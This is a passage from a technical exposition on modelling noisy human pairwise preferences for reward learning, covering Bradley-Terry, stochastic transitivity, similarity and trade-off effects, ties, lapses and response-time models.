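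If chance isn't the explanation, annotators were probably judging something that the reward function didn't measure. For example, they might have preferred a steady grip while the reward depended on the angle of the pen. A mistake in recording which clip was on which side could also cause this result. Yang and colleagues describe the disagreement as noise and blame it for limiting their method's performance, but noise would make the labels uninformative, not systematically opposed to the reward function. Reversing every label in the first dataset would cut its contradiction rate from 60% to 40%, whereas reversing random guesses would leave the rate near 50%. Training a reward model on more labels of this kind would only fit it more closely to a different goal.

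Yang and colleagues' agents still performed fairly well on the two pen tasks, scoring slightly below a rival method on one and above it on the other. The labels may have contained useful information about good movements that the reward missed, but training on these tasks also encouraged the agents to imitate the recorded movements, so it is hard to tell how much they learned from the labels.

### Whether the curve is logistic

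A gradual rise in errors is consistent with many models. Ryan defines a *Fechner model* as one in which the choice probability never falls as the utility difference rises, and equals one half when the utilities are equal. The logistic and normal curves meet this definition, as do many others.

Duffy and Smith tested a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*, which follows from any Fechner model in which the higher-utility item always has a choice probability above one half. The condition requires that if people pick A over B and B over C at least half the time, they pick A over C at least as often as either. This held for 54 of the 56 sets of three lines. The median in 100 simulations of the experiment was also 54, so chance can account for the two failures. But the condition is much weaker than the Bradley-Terry formula. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 67% of the time,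 the condition allows A to beat C at any rate from 67% upward, while the Bradley-Terry formula requires 75%.

They also compared the two curves directly. Gumbel noise, which produces the logistic curve, described the errors better than normal noise did. They tested the method on data simulated with each kind of noise, and it identified the right kind in 92% to 97% of cases. *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, an earlier study of the same kind, also favored Gumbel noise. It found evidence that the presence of other lines didn't affect people's relative preference between two lines, as Luce's axiom requires.

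This is the best evidence for the logistic curve among these experiments, but it concerns lines, which differ in only one visible way. It also compares only two candidate curves. A few careless answers could make normal noise look logistic, because the curves differ mainly on pairs that are far apart. If people answered at random 1% of the time, the normal curve's error rate at d = 5 would rise from about 1 in 1,150 to about 1 in 170, close to the logistic curve's 1 in 150.

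For chatbot answers, a comparable test would take far more judgments per pair than developers usually collect. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. The logistic curve predicts that A beats C in 98.8% of comparisons, and the normal curve predicts 99.5%. Telling these predictions apart with 95% reliability would take about 1,800 independent judgments of A against C, even if nobody answered carelessly.

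## Why similar features can make a close pair easy to judge

People choose less consistently as two utilities converge, but in the lottery experiment with repeated questions, the utility difference explained only about 5% of the variation across individual students and pairs. Some of the remaining variation may depend on how much the two options have in common. In the Bradley-Terry model, the error rate depends only on the utility difference d, so at d = 0.1 it is 47.5% whether the two items are near-copies or have nothing in common.

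### The bicycle and the pony

A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child still can't decide between the pony and a second bicycle, which is identical to the first except that it has a bell. But when the choice is between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

*Moderate Utility*, by He and Natenzon, traces the idea to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who described it in 1958 using two bundles of goods. A 1965 handbook chapter by Luce and Suppes credits L. J. Savage with the version about the bicycles and the pony. The psychologist Amos Tversky later retold it using trips to Paris and Rome, with a small cash bonus in place of the bell.

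No set of Bradley-Terry utilities fits this child's choices. Suppose the plain bicycle beats the pony half the time, and the bicycle with the bell beats the plain one 99% of the time. The plain bicycle and the pony then have equal utility, and the bell adds 4.6 units. This puts the bicycle with the bell 4.6 units above the pony, so the model predicts that it beats the pony 99% of the time. If the bell adds only 0.05 units, the model predicts a plausible 51% against the pony, but it also predicts 51% against the plain bicycle instead of 99%.

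The child's choices contradict Bradley-Terry with only two options at a time. Near-copies cause a different problem for Luce's axiom in larger menus. In Gérard Debreu's example of two buses and a train, retold in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014), choices split evenly within every pair, and they violate the axiom only when all three options are on the menu.

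### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. This rule has several versions when choices are noisy. Suppose evaluators pick A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires them to pick A over C at least half the time.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires them to pick A over C more often than the smaller of the other two rates, unless all three rates are equal.
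- *Strong stochastic transitivity*, the condition that Duffy and Smith tested with lines, requires them to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of the two rates, and more often if both rates exceed one half.

For example, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the conditions allow the following rates for A over C.

| Condition | A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | 50% or more |
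| Moderate transitivity | more than 60% |
| Strong transitivity | more than 80% |
| Bradley-Terry model | 86% |

Bradley-Terry implies the strong condition because the utility difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. If neither of those is negative, their sum is at least as large as either, and a larger difference always means a higher choice probability.

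The child's choices satisfy moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity. The child almost always picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, and picks the plain one over the pony half the time. Moderate transitivity then requires only that the child pick the bicycle with the bell over the pony more than half the time.

### Rectangles, lotteries and frogs

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that Tversky and Russo published in 1969. They showed prison inmates in Michigan pairs of rectangles and asked which had the larger area. Area stands in for utility, so the correct answer doesn't depend on taste. Of these rectangles, He and Natenzon single out three, one slightly larger than the other two, which had equal areas. People chose correctly 85% of the time when the larger rectangle appeared with the one of similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it appeared with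 the one of a different shape, although the difference in area was the same. They split evenly between the two rectangles of equal area.

To match the even split, Bradley-Terry must give the two smaller rectangles the same utility. The larger rectangle is then ahead of both by the same d, so the model must predict the same choice probability for both comparisons. If each of the three pairs had appeared equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model would predict 78% and 74% where people scored 85% and 67%. Of the two equal rectangles, it would also rank the one whose shape differed from the larger one's about 0.27 units higher, because that one lost to the larger rectangle less often.

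A better link function would not solve this. Tversky and Russo proved that strong transitivity holds exactly when the probability of choosing an item depends only on the two items' utilities, rising with its own and falling with the other's. So no model of this kind can fit data that violate strong transitivity, even if its noise grows with utility.

Similar patterns occur outside perception. In an experiment that He and Natenzon take from Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), 21 students chose between lotteries. The experimenters adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until each student was about equally likely to pick either. They then added a third lottery with a larger prize and a higher chance of winning than the safer one. Students picked it over the safer lottery 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78%. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, preferred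 call B to call A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in 69%. The last figure violates strong transitivity, which would require more than 84%, but satisfies moderate transitivity, which requires only more than 63%. A 1992 review by Mellers and colleagues concluded that choices frequently violate strong transitivity but often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions.

### Dividing the utility difference by a distance

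The psychologist Henry Halff proposed a model in 1976 that allows for these results. He and Natenzon call it the *moderate utility model*:

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / D(A, B))

F is a link function, and D(A, B) is a distance that measures how different the items are. The distance is zero only between an item and itself, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. It serves as the temperature T, but with a separate value for each pair. If all distances are equal and F is logistic, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

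With a logistic F, the log odds of a choice equal d/D. They are 1.73 for the similar rectangles (85%) and 0.71 for the dissimilar ones (67%). Since d is the same for both pairs, the distance D must be about 2.45 times as large for the dissimilar pair. With a normal F, it would be about 2.36 times as large. For close pairs, the number of answers needed for a reliable majority grows with the square of the noise, so a distance 2.45 times as large requires about six times as many answers.

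Thurstone's general model allows the impressions of two items to vary together, which may be one reason why similarity reduces noise. Suppose an evaluator overestimates tall shapes on a given trial. If both rectangles are tall, the error raises both impressions and mostly cancels in the comparison, but it remains if only one is tall. With normal noise, the model would match the two accuracy rates if impressions of the dissimilar rectangles varied independently and impressions of the similar ones had a correlation of about 0.82.

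Another special case is Tversky's *elimination by aspects*, in which a person picks a desirable aspect and rejects any option that lacks it. Aspects that both options share can't decide the choice. With two options, the probability of choosing A is the total importance of the aspects that only A has, divided by the total importance of all the unshared aspects. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of strengths, with the shared aspects removed. Suppose the bicycle and the pony share no aspects and are each worth 10, and the bell is worth 0.5. The bicycle with the bell beats the pony with probability 10.5/20.5, or 51%. It always beats the plain bicycle, because the bell is the only aspect the two bicycles don't share.

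He and Natenzon prove that choice probabilities over any finite set of items fit a moderate utility model exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. The proof that the model implies moderate transitivity is short. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. The utility difference between A and C is the sum of the differences for the pairs A, B and B, C, while the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the distances for those pairs. The ratio of utility difference to distance for A and C is therefore at least the smaller of the ratios for the other two pairs, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever happens less often. Proving the converse requires finding suitable utilities and distances for any choice probabilities that satisfy moderate transitivity.

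Data can still contradict the moderate utility model, despite its extra freedom. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. Weak transitivity would be satisfied if A beat C just 51% of the time, but the moderate utility model requires at least 95%. For five items, weak transitivity permits more than 17 times as many orderings of the choice probabilities as the moderate utility model does.

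When distance also affects choices, choices reveal less about preference strength. In their proof, He and Natenzon number the items in order of preference, use those numbers as utilities, and choose distances that account for everything else. Without further assumptions, choice probabilities establish the order of the utilities but not how far apart they are. If one item is chosen over another 90% of the time, the reason could be a large utility difference or a short distance. The Bradley-Terry method of inferring preference strength from choice frequencies works only if all distances are equal or the researcher can measure them separately.

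### Better in one respect, or better on balance

"Distance" can be confusing here, because items that are far apart in utility are easier to compare, while items that are far apart in other ways are harder. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, separate the two. They split the distance between items into a vertical part, v, which is proportional to the utility difference, and a horizontal part, h, which leaves utility unchanged. The choice probability is then

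F(v / √(v² + h²))

A larger v always makes the choice easier, and a larger h makes it harder unless v is zero, in which case the choice is a coin toss whatever h is. When fitted to 3,744 of Tversky and Russo's trials, the model followed the observed choices closely with only three free parameters. The trials used ten rectangles of five sizes and two shapes, one five times as tall as it was wide and the other one and a half times. For the same difference in area, the estimated horizontal distance was 0.269 between rectangles of different shapes and 0.053 between rectangles of the same shape. This ratio of about five is larger than the 2.45 above partly because h leaves out the vertical part of the distance.

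*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) proposes that people find it hard to weigh advantages against disadvantages. This could explain why differences in shape make the areas of rectangles hard to compare. The larger of two rectangles with the same proportions is both taller and wider, so there is nothing to weigh. A rectangle with different proportions may be wider but shorter.

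In their theory, an evaluator gets a noisy signal about which item is better, and the signal is more reliable when the comparison is easier. For items with several features, ease depends on the ratio

|u(A) − u(B)| / Σ |wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)|

where aₖ and bₖ are the amounts of feature k in A and B, and wₖ is its weight in utility. The denominator adds up the differences in utility feature by feature, ignoring their direction. If A is the better item, with advantages worth G units and disadvantages worth L, the ratio is (G − L)/(G + L). It equals 1 when A has no disadvantages, a case called *dominance*, and approaches 0 when the advantages and disadvantages almost cancel.

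Suppose three features have equal weights, and A scores 10, 7 and 9 on them while B scores 3, 15 and 5. A is ahead by 7 and 4 points on two features and behind by 8 on the other, so its overall lead is 3 and the ratio of that lead to the total of the differences is 3/19, or 0.16. If A's scores change to 3, 14 and 9, its lead is still 3, but it is ahead by 4 on one feature, behind by 1 on another and tied on the third, so the ratio rises to 3/5, or 0.6. Shubatt and Yang predict that people will find the second comparison easier, although Bradley-Terry gives the same choice probability for both.

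The choice of distance matters because some formulas make trade-offs look easier to judge than dominance, where the better item has no disadvantage. Suppose one item scores 4, 0 and 0 on three equally weighted features, another scores −1, 2 and 3, and each is compared with an item that scores 0 on all three. Both lead by a total of 4. The straight-line distance is 4 for the first item and about 3.7 for the second, so a model based on it predicts that people will choose more accurately when the better item has a disadvantage. Shubatt and Yang's distances are 4 and 6, which reverses the prediction.

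Dominance can only be part of the explanation. Under this theory, an item that is better in one respect and equal in every other is as easy to choose when its advantage is tiny as when it is huge. But people compare weights or lines on a single feature, and they still make more errors as the items get closer. Shubatt and Yang accept that their model suits cases where people can clearly rank the options on each feature, and that He and Natenzon's model better suits cases where differences within a feature are also hard to judge. People can therefore make errors on a close pair because a difference is too small to notice, or because they notice every difference but can't weigh them against each other.

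### Phone plans, delayed payments and lotteries

Shubatt and Yang tested the theory on three sets of choices. In a new experiment, people chose between phone plans on behalf of a customer whose budget and data use they knew. The plans had two to four kinds of charges, such as a monthly fee and a price per gigabyte, and people could earn more by choosing the plan that cost the customer less. In another experiment, people chose between payments of different sizes, due at various times over the next two years. The two experiments covered about 1,760 pairs and more than 66,000 decisions. For the third set, they combined existing datasets of choices between lotteries, which together covered nearly 10,000 pairs and over a million decisions.

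When choosing between the phone plans, people made errors about 5% of the time if one plan came close to dominating the other, and more than four times as often for the pairs with the lowest ratios. They also felt less certain about the low-ratio pairs and answered less consistently when they saw the same pair again. These relationships remained after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the difference in cost, so the size of the saving doesn't explain them.

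They also fitted models to the share of people who chose each option. The table compares the best-fitting version of their model with the best existing behavioral model they tested. The last column shows how much of the predictable variation their model captured, measured against a benchmark that combined fitted models with a neural network.

| Choices | Variation explained by the best existing model | Variation explained by the trade-off model | Share of predictable variation |
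|---|---|---|---|
| Phone plans | 34% | 36% | about 70% |
| Delayed payments | 79% | 89% | over 90% |
| Lotteries | 59% | 72% | over 90% |

For phone plans, the new model was only slightly better than the existing one, but the two models captured different patterns, and combining them explained 42% of the variation.

The phone-plan data are the cleanest test because the cheaper plan is known and people's tastes don't matter. But the difference in cost between plans took only two values, so we can learn little from the data about how errors change as utilities get closer. Comparing phone bills is also partly arithmetic, which may make trade-offs harder than they are when people judge writing.

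In the payment and lottery data, nobody knows which option is right for a given person. Shubatt and Yang counted a choice as an error if it went against a preference model fitted to the same choices. This measure is partly circular, since people will split almost evenly on pairs to which the fitted model assigns nearly equal values. Consistency on repeated pairs also fell as the ratio fell, and this is better evidence because measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In the lottery data, however, people saw a pair again immediately after answering, so they may have remembered their answer.

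Asking people to put a price on each item doesn't avoid the problem. Shubatt and Yang asked 151 people to choose between lotteries and to value them. People usually chose the safer lotteries but gave higher cash values to the riskier ones. When asked what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each lottery, they valued the safer ones more highly. Shubatt and Yang's explanation is that some lotteries are hard to compare with cash, and that this difficulty pulls people's valuations toward the middle of the list of prices on offer. Whitfill and Slocum used payments for better chatbot answers to measure preference strength, and these could be distorted in a similar way if some improvements are harder than others to compare with money.

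### One factual error, or two styles of essay

Suppose two drafts of a report are identical except that one gives the wrong year for an election. The correct draft is better by 0.5 units. Two essays on the same election also differ by 0.5 units, but one is clearer, which is worth 4 units, and the other is more vivid, which is worth 3.5. Bradley-Terry predicts that evaluators will pick the better text 62% of the time in both cases.

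In Shubatt and Yang's theory, the ratio is 1 for the drafts and 0.5/7.5, or about 0.07, for the essays. If we use the same straight-line link function as elimination by aspects, evaluators always pick the correct draft but pick the better essay only 53% of the time. We would then need about 600 answers about the essays for the majority to be right 95% of the time, compared with 42 under Bradley-Terry.

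This prediction for the drafts assumes that evaluators notice the error. If only 30% of evaluators know the right year and the rest guess, the correct draft wins 65% of the time, which is close to the Bradley-Terry figure. Highlighting the changed words would help evaluators find the difference, but they would still have to know or look up the correct year. Shared features therefore make a comparison easier when the remaining difference is easy to find and evaluate, as with a missing paragraph or an obvious typo.

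The evidence on chatbot answers doesn't settle how much this matters. When Shen and colleagues trained larger reward models only on less similar pairs, the models did about as well as models trained on random pairs. One possible reason is that similarity has opposing effects on the labels. Similar answers tend to be closer in utility, which makes labels noisier, but they also involve fewer trade-offs, which makes labels more reliable. The experiment didn't measure the two effects separately.

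Noise of this kind would also weaken the earlier advice to ask about pairs that are close in utility but have very different features. Under Bradley-Terry, doubling the feature differences in such a pair quadruples the information an answer gives about the feature weights, as long as the choice remains close to even. If the distance also doubles, the information stays the same.

### Reward models that allow for similarity

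None of the training losses described earlier takes account of how much two responses have in common. A developer could add this to the Bradley-Terry loss by dividing the predicted gap by a distance:

−log σ(Δr / D(A, B))

Suppose evaluators prefer a clean response to a copy with one typo 95% of the time. If the model ignores the distance between the responses, the best-fitting reward gap is 2.94. If it divides the gap by a distance of 0.1, the best-fitting gap is only 0.29, so the reward model can predict a near-unanimous choice without giving the typo a large penalty.

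The distance between two items is hard to determine. If each pair has one label and its own adjustable distance, a very large distance can account for any label that contradicts the scores. The developer therefore has to estimate distances from repeated judgments, or compute them from features with a rule that applies to every pair. Embeddings give a convenient measure of similarity, but they don't show which differences evaluators care about. Changing one word may make a text's main claim false while barely altering its embedding. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, noise also varies between pairs, but it depends on attention rather than similarity.

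*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) changes the utility difference instead of the noise. It assumes that people compare two items only on the features that stand out, and it applies the Bradley-Terry formula to those features alone. In one version, these are the few features on which the two items differ most. The weights can still be fitted by ordinary logistic regression, and the model can make predictions about items that were not in the training data.

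Bower and Balzano discuss a study in which people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B every time, B beat C 67% of the time, and A beat C 70% of the time. This violates strong transitivity, which requires A to beat C every time, but satisfies moderate transitivity. Bower and Balzano suggest that A's shape differed from the others in one obvious way, while B and C looked alike on many features, so people had to consider all of them. Similarity made that comparison harder because it left no single deciding difference. Similar items are therefore easy to compare only when few differences remain and most of them favor the same item.

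Relying on salient features can also produce consistent errors. Suppose three essays have the following scores for clarity, evidence and humor, and each feature has a weight of 1.

| Essay | Clarity | Evidence | Humor | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The essays have equal utility, so the ordinary model predicts that each essay has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. If evaluators compare each pair only on the feature with the largest difference, A beats B on clarity, B beats C on evidence, and C beats A on humor, each with probability σ(2), or 88%. If B's score for evidence rises to 2.3, B becomes better than A overall, but A still wins 88% of their comparisons, so collecting more answers would only strengthen the support for the wrong choice.

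The moderate utility model can't describe such a cycle, because it always predicts that people choose the item with higher utility more than half the time. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, found that people's choices run in consistent and predictable cycles under certain experimental conditions. A salient-feature model allows for these cycles while still assuming one true ranking based on all the features. To learn that ranking, a researcher needs comparisons that reveal the weight of every feature. If evaluators judge each pair only by the one feature that stands out, and that feature is never humor, their choices contain no information about humor's weight.

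## Ties, thresholds, lapses and response times

In the models so far, an evaluator has to pick one of two items, and the researcher records only her pick. But evaluators may find two items indistinguishable, answer without reading, or take a long time to decide. Models that allow for these behaviors often give the same choice probability for a close pair as Bradley-Terry does, but through a different mechanism.

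### Differences too small to notice

In 1956, three years before he published his choice axiom, Luce described a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. He imagined 401 cups, from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the last. The person can't tell any cup from the next, yet she prefers the first to the last. Luce called this preference structure a *semiorder*. In the simplest semiorder, she prefers A to B only if the utility difference d exceeds a threshold η, and is indifferent when neither item leads by more than η.

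If she must choose and tosses a coin when indifferent, she picks the better item with probability 1/2 when the difference is at most η, and with probability 1 when it is larger. With η = 0.5, she picks A 50% of the time at d = 0.1 or d = 0.4, and always at d = 0.6. Repeated direct comparisons can't reveal the better of two items whose difference is below the threshold, but comparing each with a third item can. Suppose A is 0.1 better than B, and B is 0.45 better than C. She always picks A over C, because the difference is 0.55, but she tosses a coin between B and C, so A must be better than B.

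A single sharp threshold doesn't fit people's errors, which became gradually more frequent as the lines got closer in length. But thresholds may vary between evaluators. Suppose they are spread evenly from 0 to 2. At d = 0.1, 5% of evaluators notice the difference and pick A, while the other 95% choose at random, so A wins 52.5% of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Up to d = 2, the probability of choosing A is 1/2 + d/4, the same straight line that approximates the logistic curve for close pairs. So when A wins 52.5% of the time, we can't tell from that alone whether every evaluator leans slightly toward A or a few clearly prefer it and the rest see no difference.

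The economist Sean Horan's *threshold Luce rules* use a threshold in the opposite way. An evaluator never picks an option that is too far below the best one on the menu, and she chooses among the others in proportion to their strengths. With two items and a threshold of 3, close pairs are exactly as noisy as in Bradley-Terry. The probability of choosing the stronger item follows σ(d) up to 95.3% at the threshold, then jumps to 100% for larger gaps.

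### Letting evaluators call a tie

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper (1967) combined a threshold with Bradley-Terry noise. The evaluator perceives the utility difference plus logistic noise. She picks A if the perceived difference is above η, picks B if it is below −η, and otherwise calls a tie. This gives

P(A) = σ(d − η), P(B) = σ(−d − η), P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

Roger Davidson (1970) instead treated the tie as a third option, whose strength is proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' strengths:

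P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + ν√(s(A)s(B)))

The number ν sets how common ties are. The table uses η = 0.69 and ν = 1, which make ties equally common at d = 0.

| Utility difference d | Rao-Kupper: A, tie, B | Davidson: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 35.6%, 33.3%, 31.1% | 35.0%, 33.3%, 31.7% |
| 1 | 57.6%, 26.9%, 15.5% | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% |
| 3 | 90.9%, 6.6%, 2.4% | 78.6%, 17.5%, 3.9% |

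One tie is weak evidence that a pair is close, since ties are nearly as common at d = 1 as at d = 0. Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's are hard to tell apart on close pairs, but which one holds matters when researchers discard ties, as *ResponseRank* does. The remaining choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly under Davidson's model, but under Rao and Kupper's they have log odds of 0.13 at d = 0.1, so fitting Bradley-Terry to them overestimates the difference by a third.

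The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models also differ on whether offering a tie helps to order a close pair. When d = 0, a forced choice gives 0.25 units of Fisher information about d. In the Rao-Kupper model, a tie option raises this to 0.30, because the evaluator no longer has to turn a faint impression into a full vote. In Davidson's model, it lowers this to 0.17, because a third of the answers become ties, which give no information about which item is better. A researcher could test which model is closer to the truth by offering the tie option to only half of the evaluators.

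### Training on "equal" and "slightly better"

Reward models can also learn from ties and graded answers. Developers often throw them away. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Meta trained Llama 3 only on pairs with the two strongest ratings and treated those ratings as the same. They propose giving each answer a number Z between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for "same" and perhaps 0.75 for "slightly better", and using the loss

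−Z log σ(Δr) − (1 − Z) log σ(−Δr)

where Δr is the first response's predicted lead. With Z = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and the best-fitting lead for a single label is infinite. A tie has a best-fitting lead of 0, and "slightly better" has one of 1.10.

The method assumes that the average of Z for any pair equals the choice probability. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite meaning, but it asks annotators to predict other people's preferences rather than report their own. They reject the Rao-Kupper model for this purpose because it adds a parameter to tune and needs more thresholds when there are more than three answer options. However, a developer could estimate those thresholds from the data, whereas the value of 0.75 for "slightly better" is a guess about how annotators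 use the phrase.

To test the loss, Liu and colleagues took a dataset of 80,000 comparisons and treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth. They drew labels of different granularity from the resulting choice probabilities and trained two small models on each kind of label. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
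|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three answers, including "same" | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five answers | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact choice probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out comparisons from the original dataset, the differences were only about half a point or less.

These gains probably overstate what human labels would achieve, because the simulated evaluators were unusually reliable. When the choice probability is 52.5%, the three-answer evaluator says "same" 95% of the time, picks A 5% of the time, and never picks B. The first answer other than "same" reveals the order, so 59 answers are enough to find it with 95% probability, compared with about 1,080 forced choices. Real evaluators sometimes pick the worse item in a close pair, which would remove much of this advantage.

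In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 labels. When a quarter were ties, Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9%, but Llama's hardly changed, and larger shares had mixed effects. Ties improved the predicted probabilities more. Without ties, Gemma's average loss against the true choice probabilities was 6.5, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. When a quarter of the labels were ties, the loss fell to 0.6. This fits the earlier argument about contradictory labels, since ties also keep the predicted gaps from growing too large. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same score.

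*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* puts the grades in the reward model's output instead of in the labels. The model gives each response a probability for every whole-number rating on a scale, and the predicted chance of choosing A is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If both responses are equally likely to get a 1, 2 or 3, each wins a third of the time, and they tie in the remaining third. Training counts a tie as a failure, so a single label on a close pair pushes the two responses toward opposite ends of the scale. A version with 7 billion parameters averaged 70.4% on four benchmarks, against 68.6% for a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion. The two models started from different language models, so the ratings may not explain the gap. On PPE-P, the benchmark built from people's preferences, the Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3% and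 the ratings model 61.1%.

### Careless answers

A lapse is an answer given without regard to the items, for instance because the evaluator was distracted or pressed the wrong key. If lapses occur with probability ε and are equally likely to favor either item, the choice probability is

P(A over B) = (1 − ε)σ(d) + ε/2

Christiano and colleagues set ε to 10% in 2017. Evaluators then pick A at most 95% of the time, however much better it is, because they answer attentively 90% of the time and pick A in half of the other 10%. At d = 3, the probability of choosing A falls from 95.3% to 90.7%. At d = 0.1, it falls only from 52.5% to 52.2%, because the answers were already nearly random. Even so, ordering that pair takes about 1,330 answers instead of 1,080, since lapses reduce A's small lead over 50% by a tenth.

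A researcher can estimate the lapse rate, ε, from pairs in which one item is obviously terrible. If evaluators pick the terrible item 5% of the time, ε is about 10%. Close pairs are useless for this. Allowing for lapses also changes how much a reward model learns from a pick that contradicts its prediction. If the model predicts that A leads B by 6 and the evaluator picks B, the gradient weight is 0.04 instead of nearly 1, because the pick was probably a lapse.

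### Simulated evaluators with human failings

Researchers often test learning methods on simulated evaluators, since a program can produce thousands of labels for free. Evaluators with only Bradley-Terry noise lack other failings that real people have. B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues released in 2021, adds four of these. Its evaluators compare clips of a simulated robot, and the program has access to the robot's true reward.

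- They are short-sighted and give more weight to the end of a clip. A reward k steps before the end counts for γᵏ of its value, where γ is below 1.
- They skip a comparison if neither clip contains enough reward.
- They call two clips equal if their total rewards differ by less than a threshold, as in a semiorder.
- They make mistakes, which reverse the answer with a fixed probability. Reversing 10% of answers limits accuracy to 90%, the same as a lapse rate of 20%.

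A short-sighted evaluator, who gives earlier steps less weight, can see a clear difference between two clips of nearly equal utility. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the last 10 steps of a 25-step clip carry 70% of the weight. Suppose two clips each earn one unit of reward in total, one on its first step and the other on its last. The second seems 0.92 units better to the evaluator, who picks it 72% of the time at a temperature of 1.

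B-Pref's noise settings remain in use. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, trained simulated robots to suit up to 100 scripted users who preferred different speeds, heights or levels of energy use. With 12 users, B-Pref noise lowered their method's average satisfaction score from 0.51 to 0.39 in one task and slightly raised it in the other three. This is weak evidence that the method tolerates noisy evaluators, because Kim and Choi trained every reward model until it agreed with at least 90% of held-out noise-free labels, which a developer working with people does not have.

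### How long a decision takes

People usually decide faster when one item is much better. The *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of quick choices in psychology, explains both the choice and its timing. Evidence W starts at zero and changes randomly from moment to moment, with an average rate of change v called the *drift*. The evaluator picks A if W reaches the boundary +a first and B if it reaches −a first. The choice probability p and the mean decision time can be derived in four steps.

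1. Over a time t without a decision, W changes by vt on average, with a variance of t.
2. The average of e^(−2vW) therefore stays at its starting value of 1. The drift multiplies it by e^(−2v²t), and the random spread multiplies it by e^(2v²t).
3. At the moment of decision, W is a with probability p and −a otherwise, so pe^(−2av) + (1 − p)e^(2av) = 1. Solving this gives p = σ(2av).
4. The average of W at that moment is a(2p − 1). It also equals the drift times the mean decision time. The mean time is therefore a(2p − 1)/v, or (a/v)tanh(av), which approaches a² as v approaches zero.

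If the drift is proportional to the utility difference, v = kd, the choice probability is σ(2akd), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1/(2ak). A cautious evaluator sets her boundary a further out, so she decides more slowly and has a lower temperature. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses a = 1/2 and k = 1, which gives exactly σ(d) and a mean time of tanh(d/2)/(2d).

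| Utility difference d | Choice probability | Mean decision time, relative to a tie | Fisher information, choice only | Fisher information, choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 98% | 0.235 | 0.245 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 92% | 0.197 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 60% | 0.045 | 0.151 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 0.007 | 0.099 |

Slow answers are therefore only a rough sign of a close pair. Mean time hardly changes between d = 0 and d = 0.5, while individual times vary by about 80% of their average. Distinguishing these two cases by time alone would take more than 4,000 answers, whereas 42 choices are enough to find the better item at d = 0.5. Response time also doesn't indicate which item is better, because the model predicts that wrong answers take as long as right ones on the same pair. Response times are most useful for lopsided pairs, where evaluators nearly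 always make the same choice. At d = 5, recording the time makes an answer about 15 times as informative.

Response times can also partly resolve the earlier puzzle about Anna, who picks A 90% of the time, and Ben, who picks it 75%. If they have the same drift and Anna is only more cautious, her boundary is twice as far out and she takes 3.2 times as long as Ben on average. If they have the same boundary, her drift is twice his and she takes 20% less time on average. But drift in the model is relative to the noise in the evidence, so a higher drift could mean that Anna cares more or that her impressions are clearer.

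### Learning from response times

The formula for mean time gives a simple way to estimate the utility difference. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is proportional to that difference. When an evaluator picks the better item ten times out of ten in each of two pairs but takes half as long on the second, the estimated difference is twice as large for the second pair, whereas Bradley-Terry fitted to either pair alone would give an infinite difference.

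*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this estimate in a system that tries to find the option a person likes best in a limited amount of her time. Its motivating example is an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look identical, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. In simulations based on three real datasets, the system identified the best option more reliably when it used response times. The benefit came from strong preferences. Response times added little on weak ones but did no harm, as one would expect from the table.

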